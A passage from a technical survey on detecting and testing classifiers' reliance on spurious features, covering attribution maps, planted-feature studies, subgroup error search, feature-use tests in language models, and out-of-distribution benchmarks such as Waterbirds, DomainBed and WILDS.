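where $D$ is a set of reference images and $\alpha$ is how far along the way the gradient is taken. Integrated Gradients is the same method with a single reference image. In a linear model the gradient of an input is its weight, so the score is the weight times the difference between the input and its average in the reference set. If a marker adds 2 to the output and half the reference images have one, the marker scores +1 where it is present and −1 where it is absent.

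Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the model's output, $f(x)$. Each unit divides its share of the output among the units that fed into it, until every pixel has a score and the scores add up to $f(x)$. Many ways of dividing the output satisfy that condition, so two versions of LRP can give different pixel scores for the same model and image.

### The source tag on the horse photographs

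*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known discovery made with such maps. The study compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising an image's contents. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse" and "car".

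On some horse photographs, the network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's output for "horse" but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

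Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

Thousands of maps are too many to study one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps automatically. For the horse photographs this gave four clusters: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the source tag in upright pictures, and the source tag in wide pictures. The grouping also revealed that the neural network had learned to use plain blue borders as a sign of an aeroplane, which the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 categories. The network needed square inputs, so software filled in the borders of each photograph, and aeroplane pictures mostly got plain blue ones. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

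### COVID-19 X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined networks built like the COVID-19 detectors that other teams had recently published. The 408 positive X-rays in the main dataset came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. The networks lost half their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

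Expected Gradients maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the markers for left and right, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained two image-to-image networks, one to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and the other to do the reverse. These networks changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but also changed the markers and the image borders. Because the networks learn from the two sets of images without using the classifier, their changes show differences that a classifier could use but don't show whether it uses them.

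DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing them by about 280. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. The test used only one pair of images, so it does not measure the average effect of a marker.

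Janizek warned in an article by the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, that a system may seem to work well on a few X-rays and that its problems become clear only across many.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* searches the data directly, using classifiers that were each trained to detect one kind of shortcut and certified before use. The search found that sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative images in a public collection called COVIDx, but it found neither shortcut in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Such a search can alert developers to shortcuts before they train a model, but it covers only the kinds that someone has built a classifier to detect.

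In both the horse and the COVID-19 studies, the maps highlighted a possible nuisance feature, and editing the images confirmed that the model depended on it. These successes do not show how often maps miss a dependence or highlight something the model ignores.

### Testing the maps on planted features

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured both. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same feature to images that a model had not assigned to that class and counted how often the model's prediction changed to that class. They classified a model as dependent on the feature if its prediction changed more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it changed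 less than 10% of the time for every planted feature and class.

The similarity score used to compare maps is 1 for identical images and far below 0.1 for random ones. For hand X-rays with the tag, the dependent models' maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For the dog photographs, the ranges overlapped, with dependent models scoring 0.71 to 0.88 and normal models 0.73 to 0.81. A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

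An investigator who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps of dependent and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. That is debatable for three of the four methods, which scored below 0.4, a level described in the paper as weak similarity. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still reveal an unknown spurious correlation when researchers compare a model that has learned it with one that hasn't. But an investigator usually has no clean model for comparison.

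The same study tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the investigator defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the investigator tested for them, but its scores for other concepts did not reveal either. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a particular answer, and they helped only when the investigator chose a test image that contained the planted feature.

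Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who had not been warned about spurious signals gave the model that depended on one a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions and 3 if they saw any kind of explanation, so explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. Only the group that had been warned and used TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

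### The watermark study

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether maps highlight a feature because the model learned to use it or because it stands out in the picture. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each kind of set, and the average AUCs show that only the networks trained on the first kind had learned to use the watermark as a clue.

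| Watermarks in training | AUC, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats marked | AUC, half of each marked | AUC, none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The researchers applied five attribution methods to every network, on the same test images with and without a watermark. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was around 2 with a watermark and around 1 without one, whichever set the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on the first set or the second explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, also highlighted the watermark.

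In another experiment they reversed the coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods, including one version of LRP, now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present. So these scores depended heavily on the size of the input numbers.

However, a watermark could be bright on the map even when the network had not learned it as a shortcut. Networks that had never seen a watermark did worse on marked images, with an AUC of 0.847 instead of 0.898 on the first test set, so they lacked output invariance even though they had not learned a shortcut. A network trained on the second set may use the watermark's pixels to work out what is underneath. The map looks much the same in all these cases, but a developer would want to respond differently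 to each.

Clark and colleagues used one network design and default settings, so other combinations might do better. They also suggest that the horse tag may have been bright in the 2019 maps only because it was conspicuous. The neural network's maps of the same photographs highlighted the horse and rider, which counts against this, but the two classifiers' designs were too different for the comparison to be conclusive. The cutting and pasting is better evidence than either set of maps.

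### Searching for groups with many errors

Another approach starts from the model's mistakes. The investigator supplies a table of test cases with their correct labels and the model's predictions, and a program looks for groups, such as "women over 70", in which the model is wrong unusually often. No one has to name the group beforehand, but the table must have columns that can describe it.

A program that tests many groups will find some that look bad by chance. A table with 20 yes-or-no columns has 40 groups defined by one column and 760 defined by two. If the model is equally accurate in all 800 and the program flags every group with a p-value below 0.05, it will flag about 40. Adding ten irrelevant yes-or-no columns raises the number of groups to 1,800 and the expected number of false alarms to about 90.

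The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each group, for example by dividing the 5% threshold by 800, but the test then misses real problems. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases overall but on 6 of the 40 cases in one group. The probability of at least 6 errors by luck is about 1.4%. That would be a reason for concern if this were the only group tested, but it is far above the 0.006% that the corrected test requires.

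Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, try to avoid both errors by testing fewer groups. Their system, SMART, gives a language model a description of the data and asks where the classifier is likely to fail and why. It turns each suggestion into a filter on the table and checks it against the data. For a classifier of medical data, it suggested that accuracy would be lower for elderly patients and for those with several illnesses. Accuracy was 19 percentage points lower for patients aged 72 or over, but the data did not support the second suggestion.

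On five real datasets with added random columns, the older search programs used more of these columns to define groups as more were added, while SMART consistently avoided them. In another test, Rauba and colleagues simulated data on reoffending with five columns (gender, race, age, income and education) and replaced some of a classifier's predictions for chosen groups with random guesses. The table shows the average share of these groups that each program missed over 20 runs.

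| Program | One failing group | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0% | 5% | 38% |
| DivExplorer | 5% | 40% | 72% |
| SliceLine | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Pysubgroup | 65% | 75% | 68% |
| Autostrat | 75% | 88% | 92% |

This is a favourable test for SMART, because gender, race and age are among the first things a language model would suggest. SMART works only on tables and needs meaningful column names. It could also rule out a column that matters. Rauba and colleagues give patient ID as an example of an irrelevant column, but if each hospital issues its own range of numbers, the ID reveals the hospital.

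Even a perfect search of this kind finds errors rather than dependence. In the earlier example, it would flag the same patients for models A and B, those whose lung sign and hospital marker disagree. The results would differ only if the search also split the cases by true label, as analysts do when measuring worst-group accuracy.

### Features that a network contains, responds to or uses

An investigator can also look for suspicious features inside the network. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the first one's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which a person can label. If one of them is active only on images from Mount Sinai, the classifier's predictions may depend on which hospital an image came from.

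A search may find a feature that the network ignores. A feature is decodable if its value can be read from the network's internal activity. It can steer the output if artificially changing that activity changes the answer. The network uses the feature if the answers it normally gives depend on the values the feature normally takes. In the CAFÉ control experiment described earlier, the hospital was decodable but had no influence on the output.

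Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, show that steering is not enough either. Their main example is a published feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, that tends to be active when a question concerns a person, film or other entity the model doesn't know. It separates unknown from known entities with an AUC of 0.745. Strongly increasing the feature made the model decline 79% of questions about unknown entities, up from 33%. An investigator could easily conclude from this that the model uses the feature to decide when to decline.

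But that increase pushed the feature far beyond its natural range. When the researchers set it to a high value within that range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2. A large artificial change may set off later computations that the feature normally doesn't affect.

To measure use, they paired questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. One test copies the feature's natural value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question, and the other does the reverse. Let $k$ and $u$ be the shares of known-entity and unknown-entity questions that the model ordinarily declines, and let $k'$ and $u'$ be the shares it declines after the copying. The two scores are

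$$\text{install} = \frac{k' - k}{u - k}, \qquad \text{remove} = \frac{u - u'}{u - k}$$

The denominator is the natural difference in how often the model declines the two kinds of question. A high install score means that the feature's value is enough to produce the behaviour, and a high removal score means that the behaviour depends on it. The same tests also covered broader directions in the internal activity of two models, and a set of 147 features that a very small model, Pythia-70M, uses to match verbs to singular or plural subjects.

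| Feature | Install | Remove |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, known–unknown direction | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, known–unknown direction | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-70M, 147 grammar features | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The grammar result shows that the tests can detect a feature that a model uses. In Llama, the natural difference was about 45 percentage points. Copying in the direction's value produced about 40 of those points, but removing the direction eliminated only about 3.

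A low removal score does not prove that the model ignores the feature. If two components carry the same information, removing one can leave the model's behavior unchanged. Che and Li also changed the direction at only one word and layer, and the rest of the network may have compensated. An investigator who finds a "hospital" feature in an X-ray network faces the same problem, although the features in this study are not nuisances.

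### What it is worth to find nothing

How reassuring an empty search is depends on how often the search misses a dependence that exists. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a dependence before the search, $m$ the share of real dependences that the search misses, and $a$ the share of clean models on which it raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

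Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model depends on a nuisance feature nobody has named, and the search never raises false alarms. If the search misses 5% of such dependences, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. If it misses 75%, as Autostrat did with one failing group, the probability falls to 43%. If the feature is a blurred background that an attribution map cannot show at all, finding nothing in the map leaves the probability at 50%.

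Developers rarely know $m$ for their own model, but they can estimate it by planting nuisance features in copies of the training data, training a model on each copy, and having people who don't know what was planted run the search. If the searchers find all of 30 planted features, the bound used earlier for flip rates gives a miss rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence.

That bound applies only to nuisances like the planted ones. Success at finding visible tags is little evidence that a search would find differences in sharpness, or a hospital's influence spread over the whole image. When a search finds only planted features, a useful report therefore lists the kinds that were planted and how many of each the searchers found, for example 28 of 30 tags and 4 of 30 blurred backgrounds. The low count for blurred backgrounds tells a developer that the model could still depend on blur.

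## Testing on shifted data: what out-of-distribution benchmarks show

A developer who cannot edit a nuisance feature, or doesn't know which one to look for, can still run an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. This means scoring the model on data distributed differently from the training data, such as X-rays from a new hospital. If the link between a nuisance and the label is different in the new data, a model that relies on the nuisance should lose accuracy. Researchers compare the OOD score with the ordinary held-out score, called in-distribution accuracy.

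### How far the link has to shift

Model A uses only a sign in the lungs, and model B uses only a hospital's marker. Each clue matches the label in 95% of the original cases. Suppose that at a new hospital the sign is just as reliable, but the marker matches the label with probability $q$. Model A's accuracy is still 95%, while model B's is $q$. The table also includes the combined model, which weights the two clues equally.

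| Marker matches label ($q$) | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Log loss of A | Log loss of combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 95% | 0.199 | 0.083 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 90% | 0.199 | 0.129 |
| 0.50 | 95% | 50% | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.199 | 0.907 |

At $q = 0.90$, model B loses five points, which looks like ordinary variation between hospitals. With 100 test cases, the standard error is 3 points, so chance could explain the drop. A larger test would rule out chance, but the new hospital's patients might still be harder to diagnose. At $q = 0.50$, model B does no better than guessing. At $q = 0.05$, it is wrong on 95% of patients. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation for that, because hard cases tend to lower a model's accuracy towards that of guessing, not far below it.

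The combined model's dependence on the marker is harder to detect. If the model follows the sign whenever the two clues disagree, its accuracy is 95% at every value of $q$, so the dependence shows up only in its probabilities. Its log loss stays below model A's until $q$ falls to about 0.82, so a developer who tested both models at a hospital with $q = 0.90$ would have reason to prefer the combined model despite its dependence on the marker.

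The choice of shift determines what an OOD test can reveal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy on coloured digits as long as colour and label were linked in the usual direction, and did badly only when the link was reversed.

If the shift changes only how often the marker agrees with the label, a model's accuracy at any hospital follows from two numbers:

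$$\mathrm{Acc}(q) = q\,a_{\text{agree}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{conflict}}$$

Here $a_{\text{agree}}$ is the accuracy on cases where the marker agrees with the label, and $a_{\text{conflict}}$ is the accuracy on the rest. Both are 95% for model A, while for model B they are 100% and 0%. A developer who has recorded the marker and has enough conflicting cases can calculate the accuracy for every $q$ without testing the model at another hospital.

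### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built an image benchmark on this principle, called Waterbirds, by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of water or land. A classifier has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the background is the nuisance. Most of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In these images the background no longer predicts the bird, so the test set includes many more of the rare combinations than the training set does.

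The usual score on Waterbirds is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label $y$ and nuisance value $z$ where the model does worst:

$$\min_{y,\,z}\; P\big(f(X) = y \mid Y = y,\, Z = z\big)$$

Sagawa and colleagues point out that if new data are some mixture of the same groups, a model's accuracy is lowest when the data consist entirely of its worst group. Its accuracy therefore can't fall below its worst-group accuracy, however the background and the bird are linked in the new data. In the X-ray example, this minimum is 95% for model A and 0% for model B.

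Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training (ERM) to fit a standard image classifier to Waterbirds. Its average accuracy on new images from the training distribution was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. They also found gaps on two other datasets. For predicting blond hair in CelebA photographs, where gender is the nuisance, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. For MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the two accuracies were 82.5% and 65.7%. The nuisance in MultiNLI is words such as "never", which are common in the contradictory sentences.

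Worst-group accuracy also gives evidence about output invariance. Because the researchers chose the backgrounds, waterbirds on water should be comparable to waterbirds on land. If a model were right on 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% of those on land, moving the birds from water to land would have to change its answer for at least 35% of them. The upper limit given earlier for accurate models also applies, so a model that is right on at least 92% of every group can change its answer for at most 16% of birds when only the background changes.

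### Training that closes the gap

Sagawa and colleagues tried to raise worst-group accuracy with a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. During training, the method increases the influence of groups with high loss, then adjusts the network to reduce the reweighted loss. It needs a record of the nuisance for every training image, but the finished model doesn't receive the nuisance as a separate input.

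At first this raised worst-group accuracy only to 76.9% on Waterbirds and left it at 41.1% on CelebA. Large networks can memorise their training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the training losses were already close to zero in every group and group DRO had almost no difference between them to correct. The researchers then prevented memorisation, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With the strong penalty, ordinary training fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare one, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, while group DRO reached 84.6%.

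The next table gives worst-group accuracy after Sagawa and colleagues had tuned each method. Upweighting means that training draws equally often from every group.

| Method (2019) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Upweighting | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 93.5% with group DRO. Some loss was to be expected, because the background helps predict the bird type as long as the data follow the training distribution.

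Scores on Waterbirds have hardly improved since. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 70.8% for ordinary training, 91.6% for group DRO, 92.3% for last-layer retraining and 92.5% for its own method. This method uses an image generator to put each bird in front of several new backgrounds, trains the network to represent these versions alike, and finishes with group DRO. Its 0.2-point lead over last-layer retraining is smaller than the variation between runs. The differences are larger on MetaShift, another benchmark with misleading contexts, where worst-group accuracy is 61.3% for ordinary training, 67.1% for group DRO, 72.8% for last-layer retraining and 81.7% for the new method.

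Last-layer retraining is the simplest of these methods. The developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except the final layer, and retrains that layer on a smaller set in which the groups are balanced. Since this works about as well on Waterbirds as group DRO, the original network must already contain good information about the bird. Its reliance on the background seems to come largely from how the final layer weights bird and background information. The method still requires someone to identify the nuisance feature and label it in each example of the balanced set.

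### DomainBed and WILDS

Developers often know that their data come from several sources but not which irrelevant features vary between them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) presents DomainBed, a collection of tests for this situation. One of its datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. A network trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth.

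Researchers had proposed many training methods for handling shifted data and reported that they beat ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art on all of them. Part of the difficulty was choosing each method's settings. A developer who picks the settings that work best on the shifted test data has used data that should have been unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they tested three such rules.

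Later work has largely upheld this result. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) notes that most existing methods do not outperform simple baselines on recent benchmarks. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the gains reported before DomainBed largely to inconsistent evaluation. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies suggesting that no method consistently beats ordinary training on DomainBed or WILDS, the other main collection.

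WILDS contains ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In Camelyon, models detect tumours in tissue slides from hospitals that supplied no training data. In CivilComments, models classify online comments as toxic or not, and the results are compared across demographic groups. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports that methods that do very well on artificial tasks still have substantial performance gaps on WILDS.

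Special training methods work well on Waterbirds but not on DomainBed. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that this is because Waterbirds and CelebA have a simple nuisance whose link with the label changes strongly, while the shifts in datasets like DomainBed's are subtler and involve many features at once. *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a correlation shift, familiar features have a new relation to the label, as when waterbirds appear on land. In a diversity shift, the new data have features that the training data lacked, as when a network trained on photographs is tested on pencil sketches. Much of the earlier research used datasets dominated by diversity shift.

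A method that stops a network from relying on an unstable correlation can't be expected to help with sketches if the network fails on them mainly because they look unfamiliar. So the DomainBed result may mean that the methods don't work, or that many of DomainBed's datasets don't contain the problem the methods were designed to solve.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues (2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted data in *Accuracy on the Line*. They found that the models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, on altered versions of standard image collections as well as on satellite and wildlife images from WILDS. They rescale each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability, which spreads out values near 100%. The models then lie close to a straight line:

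$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)\big)\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every model } f$$

with a positive slope factor $a$ and a small $\epsilon$.

The same pattern appears in more recent tests. *CNS-Bench* (2025) changes a nuisance factor in images gradually instead of all at once. Larger models did better on the changed images, but their higher in-distribution accuracy accounted for the improvement.

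If harmful spurious correlations were common, we would expect some models to gain accuracy on the training distribution by using them and to lose accuracy elsewhere. Many researchers therefore took accuracy on the line as evidence that such correlations are rare in practice. The sign and the marker show why this conclusion doesn't follow.

Suppose the marker matched the label in 99% of training cases and the sign in 95%. Take a set of models that follow the marker in a share $w$ of the cases where the two disagree, and follow the sign in the rest. Their accuracies are

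$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = 0.95 + 0.04\,w, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = 0.95 + (q - 0.95)\,w$$

When $q = 0.97$ at the new hospital, accuracy rises with $w$ both there and on familiar data, so a plot of the models shows a rising line. The model that relies entirely on the marker does best on both, with 99% on familiar data and 97% at the hospital. When $q = 0.90$, the line slopes downwards, because the same model still scores 99% on familiar data but only 90% at the hospital. The slope changes direction at $q = 0.95$, below which the marker is less reliable than the sign. The line can therefore rise even when a model depends entirely on the marker, as long as the marker is still more reliable than the sign.

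The choice of models also affects the pattern. A half-trained network that uses both clues poorly will score low everywhere. If the set contains many such networks, differences in general quality can produce a rising line even at $q = 0.90$. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues (2023), who compared a more diverse selection of models and found other patterns in some real-world datasets.

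### Are these benchmarks misspecified?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks showing accuracy on the line are misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. Such a test should penalise models that rely on those correlations. The researchers derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to do this, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. A benchmark on which it persists therefore doesn't meet the conditions.

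An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition in words. The link between non-causal features and the label must reverse in the new data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. The marker in the example meets this condition once $q$ falls below 0.95, so the link doesn't have to reverse completely.

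Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line and only a few were well specified. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit drew on DomainBed and WILDS. The researchers recommend choosing datasets without accuracy on the line and not averaging results across datasets, since an average over many poorly specified datasets can hide the result from a well-specified one. They also suggest looking for events that disrupt old correlations, such as a pandemic.

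The argument could explain DomainBed's main finding. If every correlation in the training data is still useful in the test data, ordinary training should perform best, because it uses all of them. Methods that discard some would only lose information.

A falling line doesn't prove that a benchmark is well specified. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated, so a benchmark designer who finds a falling line still has to work out its cause.

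There is also weak theoretical support for trusting in-distribution accuracy. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proves an upper limit on the error in new domains and considers it consistent with the findings of Miller and colleagues. The limit is the sum of terms that shrink with more training data and a term that measures how much the new distributions differ from the old ones. Nobody can calculate that last term without data from the new domains, and it may be large exactly when a spurious link reverses.

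Whether it is fair to call a benchmark "misspecified" depends on the purpose of the test. If a company only wants to know how well its model will do at similar hospitals, a benchmark that preserves the usual correlations may be suitable. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related view that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate. They reply that such a correlation can still harm the people or cases it doesn't fit.

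### Reversals hidden in an average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for those cases with a method called OODSelect. It searches an OOD test set for a subset on which the models that are better in distribution do worse:

1. Train many different models on the same data, up to 4,200 per dataset, and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which OOD test cases each model gets right.
3. For a chosen subset size, search for the cases that make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.
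4. Measure that correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

For chest X-rays, the models trained on four public collections and then classified images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, by whether they showed any abnormality. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset the researchers found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

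| Dataset and unfamiliar source | Test cases | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new collection | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, demographic shift | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, new photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, new wildlife camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
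| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The trend on 77% of the cases can be the opposite of the overall trend, because a small part of the test set can determine the overall trend if models differ greatly on it. For example, if one model scores 2 points lower than another on that 77% and 15 points higher on the remaining 23%, its overall accuracy is about 1.9 points higher.

A search like this is bound to find some cases on which weaker models do better, so the size of the subsets is not convincing by itself, but the researchers' checks make it more convincing. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method doesn't simply collect difficult images or wrong labels. The negative correlations also persisted, though with a different strength, when the search used one family of network designs and the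 final measurement used another. But while the researchers held out models, they used the same patients for the search and the final measurement, so the study doesn't show that the pattern would hold for a new group of patients.

A negative correlation also does not identify the nuisance. The selected wildlife images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those left out include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, which hints at the nuisance. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the X-ray subset than in the full set (68% compared with 61%), and the shares of images with medical devices also differed. The tissue slides had no detailed information that could explain the selection.

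### Other reasons for a drop

A drop in accuracy also does not prove that a model depends on a spurious feature. If the lung sign matched the label in only 90% of cases at a new hospital while the marker still matched in 95%, model A, which reads the lungs, would lose five points and model B, which reads the marker, would lose none. A developer who blamed the drop on a spurious feature would wrongly reject model A.

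Models may be less accurate on out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets because those sets contain a larger share of difficult cases. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each image by how easily models confuse its class with others. OOD test sets had higher average scores than the familiar test set, and this was a major source of the lower accuracy on them. Difficulty and spurious correlation partly overlap, because one reason the paper gives for confusion is that an image contains something typical of another class, such as the sea behind an object that isn't a ship.

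The labels may also follow different rules at the new source, as they do in the public X-ray collections described earlier. *NICO++* (2023) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and measures both in several standard benchmarks. Its own dataset has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift of those compared, so a drop in performance on it is less likely to come from changes in labelling.

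Finally, the core feature may look different in the shifted data. A sketch of a dog lacks the colour and texture of fur, which a classifier may properly use in photographs. Pneumonia may look different in children than in the adults on whom a network trained.

A developer can narrow down the cause by training a comparison model on the new hospital's own data. If that model also gets only 90%, the problem is probably the cases or labels. If it gets 95%, the original model has failed to carry over, but the cause could be an unfamiliar core feature or a nuisance. If the nuisance was recorded, the developer can test more directly whether the model depends on it by comparing accuracy between patients with the same diagnosis but different markers.

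Unlabelled data from the new source are less useful. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulates pairs of shifts that look the same in the observed variables but require opposite responses. Keeping a spurious input gave better predictions when one variable shifted, but dropping it was better when the spurious input itself shifted far enough. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that estimate a model's out-of-distribution accuracy without labels and found that they fail on datasets whose groups have a strong spurious correlation.

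### Dependence that survives a good score

An OOD test estimates the risk $R_{P'}(f)$ under a second distribution $P'$. Like the ordinary held-out test, it can't distinguish two models that give the same answers on every case that occurs under $P'$. If the new hospital uses the marker the same way as the old one, model B scores 95% there and passes.

Real-world benchmarks are likely to preserve some links of this kind. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues give the example of occupation and gender, which are associated in data from many sources. A model that relies on the association may do well on all of them. Testing at more hospitals helps only if the link is absent from at least one hospital's data, and data without the link to the marker may still contain the link to the type of scanner.

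Even a benchmark designed to break a particular correlation covers only the cases its designers collected. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group. The combinations of bird type and background stayed the same, but most existing methods had notably lower worst-group accuracy. In the paper's tests of such changes, the performance of PDE, a method that had done slightly better than the paper's own on the original data, dropped by about 34.7%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a guarantee only while the mix of cases within each group stays the same.

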